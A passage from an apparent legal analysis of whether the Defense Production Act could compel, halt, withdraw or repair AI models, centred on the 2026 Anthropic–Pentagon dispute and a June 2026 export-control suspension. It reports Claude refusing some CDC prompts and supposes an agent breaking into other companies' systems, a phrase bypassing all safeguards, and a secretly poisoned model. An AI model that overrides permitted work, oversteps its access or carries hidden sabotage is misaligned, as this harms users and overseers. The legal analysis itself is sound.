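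Legal challenges would go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A developer could no longer choose a trial court near its headquarters, and would argue before judges who normally review a written record instead of hearing witnesses. A written record would suit a dispute about what "allocate" means better than one about whether engineers can safely retrain a model by a certain date.

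The bill would also require the government to buy off-the-shelf commercial software when it spends money appropriated under the Act, unless no suitable product is available, cost-effective or practical to buy. This would push agencies to buy the models that developers already sell instead of paying for special versions.

The committee's vote was unanimous, but as of August 13 nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If the two chambers have not passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

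## The 2026 threat to make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude

The day before House members introduced that bill, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he gave the company three days to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a security risk instead of issuing an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether the order he threatened would have been legal. Its legality depends largely on whether the government wanted the existing Claude on new terms or a different version of the model.

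### Two limits that Anthropic kept

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public record of the dispute, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

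Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

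In fall 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Hegseth then made the demand a general policy. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". According to Rozenshtein, they had 180 days to do it. Anthropic therefore needed an exception to keep its two limits.

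Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

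The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the military's objection is understandable. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

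### From the ultimatum to the designation

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the February 24 meeting, and the government did not dispute her account of it. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree to drop its limits by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

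On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, by telling every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

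Neither post mentioned the Act, and *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use it. Even so, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that period. A rated order under the Act would have been the obvious legal basis for requiring this, but Hegseth cited no law. He may not have needed one, since Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition.

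### Two designations and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two supply chain laws, and Anthropic sued over both on March 9. The cases have gone in opposite directions:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Designation left in force, April 8 |
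| Main ruling | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, October 13 |

Judge Lin in San Francisco held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from all business with the company.

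The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The broader wording of section 4713 probably helped the government, but the two courts also saw the facts differently. Katsas relied partly on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. He said the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with another supplier, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

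In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law described different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. Until it does, the designation under section 4713 stands, and the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. Anthropic says the designations have lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

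Neither case involved an order under the Defense Production Act, but both are useful for judging the threat because the courts examined how Anthropic limits Claude. They also give reason to be cautious about legal forecasts. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would fail, and so far they have been right in only one of the two courts.

### What "all lawful uses" would have changed

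Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running separate safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, those safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and they cannot block anything.

The February 24 demand concerned Anthropic's usage policy. Lin called the policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The company could have met Hegseth's deadline by signing a document, without changing the model. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, also thought the demand most likely concerned the policy.

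The government later complained about the model itself as well. Lawfare, a legal publication, summarized one of the government's arguments in the San Francisco case as a concern about "undisclosed guardrails" built into Anthropic's products. The D.C. Circuit also treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk, and said they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

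In one such case, described in the San Francisco record, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Had Anthropic refused to help, new contract terms would not have been enough, because the agency would have needed a model that behaved differently. To compel Anthropic to provide one, the government would have had to order retraining.

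### Claude without the usage restrictions

If the government only wanted new terms, it could argue that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sells, since Claude's weights and capabilities would stay the same. The government could then rely on either of two powers in Title I.

Under the priority power, the government would place a rated order for Claude and insist on its own terms. Anthropic could refuse by citing its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce overrode the refusal. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power gives the government more freedom to set terms, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. The government would argue that "any lawful use" is such a condition.

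The power to compel acceptance of a contract offers some further support. A contract consists of its terms, so a president who can make a company accept one can arguably choose its terms. But by the same reasoning he could set the price at one dollar, a power that even Commerce does not claim.

Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. The record supports the factual part of this claim, at least for the department, whose terms had always included both limits. Anthropic could also point out that its usage policy covers applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A crane rental company might similarly forbid customers to lift more than ten tons. If a customer struck out that clause, the crane would be the same, but the company would be supplying it for lifts it considers unsafe.

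However, Anthropic's own conduct weakens the argument. It wrote special terms for the department, then agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions during negotiations. A judge might conclude that Anthropic bargained over the terms as it would over price or payment dates, and that they were not part of what it sold. Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual would also help the government. Anthropic benefited in San Francisco from showing that it could not interfere with Claude once the department had it, but in a case under the Act the same evidence would suggest that the terms are separate from the product.

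The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether terms of use are part of a product. If they are, the government must show that the Act can make a company supply something new, which Baker doubts. If they are not, it must still show that the president's power to set conditions on an allocation lets him remove the seller's conditions. Conditions on an allocation would normally limit the recipient, but here the government would be the recipient and would be using the power to free itself from limits.

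Legal commentators are cautious about this demand. Charlie Bullock said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language "arguably" favors the government. That seems right as a reading of the statute, but Hegseth weakened his case by saying he had many other suppliers, because Commerce's rules allow allocation only as a last resort. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI announced a contract for classified work the day after the designation, although it claimed to have kept limits much like Anthropic's. The government would have had trouble arguing that it had no alternatives, unless the president issued the order himself and set Commerce's rules aside.

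Even if the government won, Claude might still refuse some requests, because its training would be unchanged. The D.C. Circuit quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company trains Claude to respect values "such as individual privacy and political freedom". If an analyst asked Claude to build files on thousands of American protesters, it might refuse even though the contract now allowed it.

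### Claude retrained without its safeguards

To remove those refusals, the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain Claude. The government's best argument from the text is that the Act's definition of "services" covers developing any technology the president designates as critical. If he designated frontier AI as critical, retraining Claude would be a service, and he could use the allocation power to demand it.

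The last step is the weakest, because the definition shows that development can be a service but not that a company has to do development work it does not offer. Under Commerce's default rules, Anthropic could refuse a rated order for retraining on the ground that it does not perform that service. Baker's doubt about unfamiliar products would also apply.

Anthropic would also argue that a retrained Claude is a new product, and it has good technical evidence. According to the undisputed record in San Francisco, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The department and its cloud suppliers then test the new model before approving it for use. The department therefore treats each version, under its own procedures, as something it has not yet accepted.

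The government could reply that Anthropic regularly trains new versions of Claude and already makes some for national security customers. After the CDC complained about refusals, the company found a way to meet the agency's needs. On this view, supplying a Claude that refuses less is an ordinary part of Anthropic's government business, and the government would only be ordering another one.

That reply would work better for some orders than others. Anthropic has already supplied something close to a version that answers more questions about infectious disease for a health agency, but nothing in the record is close to a version trained to choose human targets. Anthropic's objection about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. The reply would be a poor answer to that objection, because training a model to stop refusing a task does not necessarily make it better at the task.

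To win, the government would have to persuade a court either that the retrained model was an existing product or that the Act covers new ones. Rozenshtein finds it easier to call the product new here than in the dispute over terms, because a retrained model "looks much more like a new product". He acknowledges the argument from the definition of services but doubts that courts would accept it, especially given the major questions doctrine. His doubts seem justified, though they are predictions about judges who have never considered the question.

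### The comparison with Apple

Rozenshtein's closest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. Apple had designed its phones to keep other people out, and the government wanted Apple's engineers to defeat that protection. An order to retrain Claude would similarly make Anthropic's engineers remove limits they had deliberately built in.

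The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests because, he reasoned, the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Anthropic could make much the same argument, since Congress has never authorized the president to dictate how a company trains its models.

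The comparison is limited because the statutes differ. The All Writs Act fills gaps in procedure and does not itself empower the government to make companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. The government would also be a paying customer, which fits the Act's purpose much better than a criminal investigation would.

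The New York ruling is weak authority for Anthropic because it came from a magistrate judge, does not bind other courts and interpreted a different law. It is more useful as evidence of how a judge may react when the government asks a company to build something that contradicts its product. Rozenshtein expects that some judges would balk at such an order even under a statute that allows compulsion.

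### Whether training a model is a form of speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. On this argument, a developer makes editorial choices when it decides what values to train into a model, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. If the government made Anthropic remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance, it would be forcing the company to express a view it rejects.

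Anthropic's training method gives the argument some support. The company wrote a document it calls a constitution, which describes the principles it wants Claude to follow, and it trains Claude to conform to that document. The D.C. Circuit quotes Amodei as saying that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A developer that only adjusted its model in response to customer complaints would have a harder time showing that it meant to express anything.

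The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court recognized that a company can express itself when it uses algorithms to choose and arrange what users see. Anthropic would say it makes similar choices when it trains Claude to answer some requests and refuse others.

The government could reply that a social media company selects from existing posts, while Claude writes new text that nobody at Anthropic has read. Several justices in *Moody* were unsure how far the principle extends, and Justice Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to an AI system. The government could also argue that a model sorting radar images into targets and non-targets is not expressing an opinion to anyone. And if only military staff could use the retrained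 model, few people would mistake its answers for Anthropic's views.

These replies are strongest for technical tasks such as reading radar images. They are weaker when Claude's output includes reasons, such as an explanation that an analyst's request would violate Americans' privacy. An order to train that answer out of the model would target the answer's content. The government would say it only wanted a working tool, and a court would have to decide whether the order regulated the model's actions or its speech.

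The 2026 rulings concerned retaliation, so they do not settle the matter. Lin held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained its limits to officials and the public. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Neither ruling depended on whether training a model is itself speech. But because the D.C. Circuit distinguished refusing a term from speaking, its reasoning would make it harder to bring a free speech claim against an order that only changed the terms.

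Rozenshtein calls the question of whether a model's training is speech "genuinely unsettled" and notes that legal writers have argued both sides. A developer would probably do better to argue first that the Act's text does not authorize retraining, because a judge who agreed would not need to decide the speech question.

### Whether Anthropic could be both essential and a risk

Critics of the designation often say that it contradicted the threat to use the Act. Endrias and Rozenshtein call this "DPA whiplash". On Tuesday Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic because its technology was important, and on Friday Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the March order that first blocked the designation, Lin wrote that the contradiction "underscores the complete lack of prior notice or process", according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. In August, Lin cited the contradiction again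 as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

A supplier can be both essential and a risk. A hospital that gets all its oxygen from one company has good reason to worry about that company because it needs the oxygen. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. Katsas took a similar concern seriously when he wrote about overly constrained models shutting down during military operations.

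The Act also requires less than the critics assume. In Heck's account, Hegseth spoke of designating Anthropic as essential to national security, but the Act has no such designation for companies. The president could compel a contract for a product that was useful to the military but not essential, as long as he deemed the contract appropriate to promote the national defense.

The contradiction is more convincing as evidence about the government's motives. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat but planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite, American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The military may have been unable to replace Claude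 immediately, which would explain the six-month period and the use of Anthropic's technology in the strikes. Michael's continued effort to sign a contract with a company he had described two days earlier as an "unacceptable national security threat" is much harder to explain.

The earlier threat also bears on whether the designation was necessary. Both supply chain laws require the government to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign in the record of what alternatives the department had considered. One possible alternative was an order under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth himself had raised a few days before. The government could fairly say that forcing a company to work is more intrusive than declining to buy from it, but the designation went well beyond declining to buy, and an order under the Act would at least have kept Anthropic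 as a paid supplier.

The conflict is real if the government wanted Claude retrained. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver an updated model that it had secretly "poisoned". That fear is hard to reconcile with an order to retrain, under which engineers the department suspected of sabotage would have built it a new model against their employer's wishes, and the department would have relied on its own tests to find anything they had hidden. The fear is compatible with an order changing the terms for the Claude models the department already had, because Anthropic could not access, alter or shut them down.

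## Whether the Act could stop, withdraw or repair an unsafe model

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to let its model do more, whereas a government that considers a model unsafe would want to restrict it or shut it down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, but it used export controls rather than the Defense Production Act. The easiest way to judge how far officials could have got with the Act is to consider hypothetical cases in which the developer objects to what they want.

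### Halting a training run

Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run when its tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer plans to finish training and add safeguards afterward. Officials learn of the result from a report under section 705 and want the run to stop now.

The closest power is allocation, because Commerce's regulation provides for directives that make a company stop or reduce production. The order might read:

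> From noon on May 4 until noon on July 3, do not use the Ohio cluster to train Model A. Hold the cluster for the defense work listed below. Do not resume training until Commerce confirms that Model A has passed the attached safety test.

The Act supports the order's first two sentences fairly well if the defense work is real. The president may allocate facilities, and these sentences move computing power from one use to another, like the directive that slowed a training run in the earlier example. If the list of defense work is empty, or officials have padded it to fill the cluster, the order allocates nothing and only forbids training. The developer could also move the run to rented machines, because the order covers only one cluster.

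Bullock and colleagues describe another route, in which the government orders a developer that fails federal safety requirements to put other work ahead of the dangerous model. For example, the government might make the developer accept a contract to build software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. That looks more like an ordinary use of Title I, but the contract would delay the model's training only if the developer didn't have enough engineers or chips to do both.

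The Act does offer a way to pause training by consent. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements, with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for carrying them out. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause together, or to limit how fast their training runs grow. This would help if each developer wanted to stop but feared that its rivals would carry on, though it would not restrain a developer that refused to join.

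### Whether an allocation can carry safety conditions

The last sentence of the order to halt training makes safety a condition of getting the cluster back. The argument for this condition starts with the statute, which lets the president allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, a term that includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The clause does not limit these conditions to quantities or dates. Bullock and colleagues also cite guidance from the committee that coordinates the Title I powers, which lists terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the threats agencies can use those powers to address. A model that teaches novices to make pathogens is relevant to at least two of these threats.

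The best precedent is *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), which arose under the Second War Powers Act of 1942. Congress took the Defense Production Act's allocation clause almost word for word from that law, which the government had used to ration fuel oil. Officials cut off a Washington dealer that had broken the rationing rules, and the dealer argued that Congress had authorized them to allocate oil, not to punish people. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that a government short of oil may take it from a wasteful dealer and send it to an efficient one. A government rationing AI chips could argue that it may likewise pass over a developer that uses them dangerously.

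Critics of Biden's 2023 order answered arguments like this by saying that the Act "is about production… not restriction". Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding, and that Commerce used section 705 in 2018 to study, among other things, security spending in the supply chain of a military transport aircraft. This is a good defense of a duty to test and report but a poor one of a ban, because a manufacturer normally tests a product so that it can keep making it.

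The critics' answer is still too simple, since allocation always restricts somebody. The government kept steel from carmakers during the Korean War and stopped companies from exporting masks in 2020, but in both cases it wanted those goods for someone else. Halting a dangerous training run, by contrast, frees chips that the government may have no use for. In the fuel oil case, the Supreme Court warned that cutting off a dealer for reasons unrelated to allocation or efficient distribution would raise quite different questions.

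A court could therefore let Commerce impose some safety conditions that protect a defense supply, such as requiring a developer to protect allocated chips from theft or to test a model that defense contractors will rely on. A ban on finishing a model that no defense program needs is much harder to justify. It is even harder if the developer already owns the cluster, because the government would be allocating the company's own property back to it with conditions.

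### Withdrawing a model that people already use

Now suppose the model is in use as an agent, which carries out tasks on customers' computers. When a password blocks its way, it has started breaking into other companies' systems. The developer thinks a warning to customers is enough. The government wants everyone moved back to the previous version, which did not do this. It would again try a directive:

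> Within six hours, stop serving Model B to all customers. Until September 30, use the same servers to run the previous version.

An allocation decides who gets something, and under this order nobody would get Model B, although the order looks like a normal directive about a service. The mismatch is worse if a court treats the model as a "material" under section 101(b). The president could then control its general distribution only after finding that the model he was withdrawing was scarce and essential to the national defense.

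The instruction to run the previous version has better support, because the developer has sold that version before. Departments could place rated orders for it, and large enough orders would leave little or no server capacity for Model B. If the developer could serve 1,000 units a day, orders for 700 units a day of the previous version would leave at most 300 for Model B. However, the government would have to pay for the 700 units and have approved programs that needed them, and the developer could rent more servers for Model B.

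A directive also binds only the companies that receive it, so if several cloud companies host the model, Commerce has to send one to each. If the developer has published the weights, export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The same is true of the Defense Production Act, which the government could use at most to restrict the large clusters that run such models.

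### Demanding the weights in order to repair them

A developer might also know about a flaw and refuse to fix it. Suppose a certain phrase bypasses all of Model C's safeguards, and the developer says that retraining would cost too much and make the model less useful. Officials decide to retrain the model themselves, so they need its weights and training code.

Requisition would have suited them best, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The nearest substitute is to make the developer accept a contract for a copy:

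> By noon on Friday, deliver a copy of Model C's weights and training code to the national laboratory named below. The laboratory may alter the copy. The government will pay a fair price.

The text gives this order some support if the developer already licenses its weights to cloud companies, because it is then already supplying them to someone. A developer that has sold only access could object that the government wants something it does not sell. Whether that objection succeeds depends on the unresolved dispute over orders for products a company does not normally supply. Section 705 could not replace the order, because it would at most let officials test the weights. The Fifth Amendment would probably require the government to compensate the developer even without the promise to pay.

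Even if the government won, it would have repaired only its own copy of Model C, and the developer would go on selling the flawed version to everyone else. To fix that version too, officials would need a second order making the developer load the laboratory's repaired weights onto its own servers and sell the result as its product. Unlike Hegseth's threat, which concerned what the military itself would receive, this order would decide what every other customer received, and nothing in Title I comes close to authorizing that.

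Bullock and colleagues suggest that agencies could attach oversight conditions to Title III contracts. Those conditions might require a developer to repair an unsafe model, but they would apply only to developers that chose to take the funding.

### Checking the work, doing it and finishing in time

An order to withdraw a model is the easiest to check, because anyone can send the model a request and see whether it answers. To check that the developer has restored an old version, officials could ask the model a set of questions and compare its answers with answers saved from the old version. Neither test would show whether the developer's staff were still using the withdrawn or replaced model. A halted training run would show up in a data center's electricity use and activity logs, but officials would have to know which data centers to look at.

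*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". That may well be right, but someone has to give the auditors access. The Act sets up no standing system of audits, so officials would have to rely on section 705 and whatever cooperation they could get.

Repairing a model would be harder to carry out and check than stopping or withdrawing it. Officials would have to confirm that the flaw was gone and that retraining had not caused new ones. Most of the people who can retrain a frontier model work for developers. Bullock and colleagues point out that section 703 lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more, and that section 710 lets them train a reserve of executives for emergencies. But the reserve had no active units in 2024,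 and a laboratory would not be short of executives anyway. The government could hire a rival developer instead, but that would give the rival its competitor's most valuable secret.

Orders under the Act can also be slow. If the government had sent Anthropic a DO-rated order on June 12, 2026, the company would have had 15 working days to respond, or until July 7 after excluding federal holidays. A DX-rated order would have required a response by June 29. The much shorter limits for disasters would probably not have applied. An allocation directive does not require the company's acceptance, but Commerce would first have to draw up its plan.

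An AI agent that is breaking into computers could do a great deal of damage in an afternoon. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that shut them down quickly, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how companies could build similar systems at each layer of AI. To require one under the Defense Production Act, the government would have to argue that it was buying something. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced, aims to require companies directly to build such switches into their systems, according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes the idea. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when.

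### The export-control order of June 2026

The government found a faster way to withdraw a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the arrangement that has developed since June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that several steps together created the system. It is "de facto" in the sense that developers in practice need the government's approval to release a model, although no statute requires it. The most forceful step was a letter to Anthropic.

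The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic now needed an export license to give any foreign national access to the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

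Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company, privately, that certain exports need a license. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department had regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

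A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

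On June 26 Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added more safeguards first. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises.

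Commerce therefore stopped two models over their developer's objection and kept them from the public until the developer had strengthened their safeguards. Nothing the government has done under the Defense Production Act comes as close to correcting a model. But Anthropic made the changes itself, and Commerce did not take the weights or retrain anything. For the first two weeks, the letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which probably made the repair harder.

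### Why export controls worked, and where they stop

Export-control law is designed to prohibit exports, so Commerce had only to require a license for Anthropic's models and not grant one. It did not have to want the models, offer to pay for them, find a shortage or show that it had tried priority orders first. To impose the same ban under the Defense Production Act, the government would have had to present it as a way of supplying someone.

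The legal basis was still doubtful. Lutnick cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use those provisions for a worldwide restriction on every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic problem that a customer who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote access to software was not an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now.

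The government's best reply is that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it vast numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that users run, yet Commerce's rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favorable to the government and calls the legal authority "plausible". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide the question.

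The letter also cut off Americans by accident. It restricted foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who were using the model to break into computers. The next developer to receive such a letter may have those checks in place.

Export controls would do little to halt the training run in the pathogen example, because the developer could train the model inside the United States and keep it there. Commerce could bar the company's foreign researchers from working with the weights, which would slow the run if many of the staff were foreign, but Americans could finish it. Export controls also would not give officials a copy of the weights to repair. If the developer published the weights, the controls would generally no longer apply,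 because they usually exempt software available to the public without restriction, according to Bullock and colleagues. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, adds that such controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which relied on developers' cooperation. It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other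 trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

The order lets officials inspect a model before most people can use it, which the Defense Production Act has never clearly allowed. But the developer must consent, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. Another Just Security analysis points out that Trump could not lawfully have required licenses without relying on a statute, and that he cited none. The June 12 letter did not strictly contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only that section and Commerce was using a separate law, though Conner does see a contradiction. Developers could still reasonably conclude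 that refusing to cooperate had become riskier.

OpenAI's next release shows how the government can use the two tools together. On June 26, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had delayed the public release without issuing an order to OpenAI.

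Outsiders do not know exactly what developers have been asked to accept. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set by statute.

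The order's tests measure only hacking ability, so the half-trained model that can help a novice make a pathogen might never count as a covered frontier model. Even if it did, the 30 days of access are tied to its release, and by then the training run that officials wanted to halt would be over.

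## Pressure without a formal order, and the dispute over relying on these powers

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because officials asked it to. Officials have long used the Defense Production Act similarly, making requests of companies that know an order could follow. The most detailed account of how this works comes from a lawsuit over late airliner deliveries.

### The telephone calls behind Eastern's late airliners

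In the mid-1960s Eastern Air Lines ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became part of McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety arrived late, by about 80 days on average. Eastern sued, and McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War for the delays. The federal appeals court decision, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (5th Cir. 1976), describes what the government had been asking of the company's suppliers.

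Since the Korean War, airliners had carried the same DO rating as military aircraft, so neither had priority. When orders conflicted, the Defense Department could apply for a higher DX rating, which took weeks. Its requests for DX ratings rose from 1,172 to 5,212 between 1965 and 1966. The department proposed removing the DO rating from airliners, but manufacturers and airlines objected. It dropped the idea on the understanding that manufacturers would put particular military orders first anyway.

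Officials called this "jawboning". One of them testified that it meant a telephone call in place of a formal directive. If the company didn't do as asked, the official said, "a directive would be issued". Pratt & Whitney, which made all of Douglas's engines, complied so that airliners would keep their rating. A landing gear maker told McDonnell Douglas by telegram that it had "no choice".

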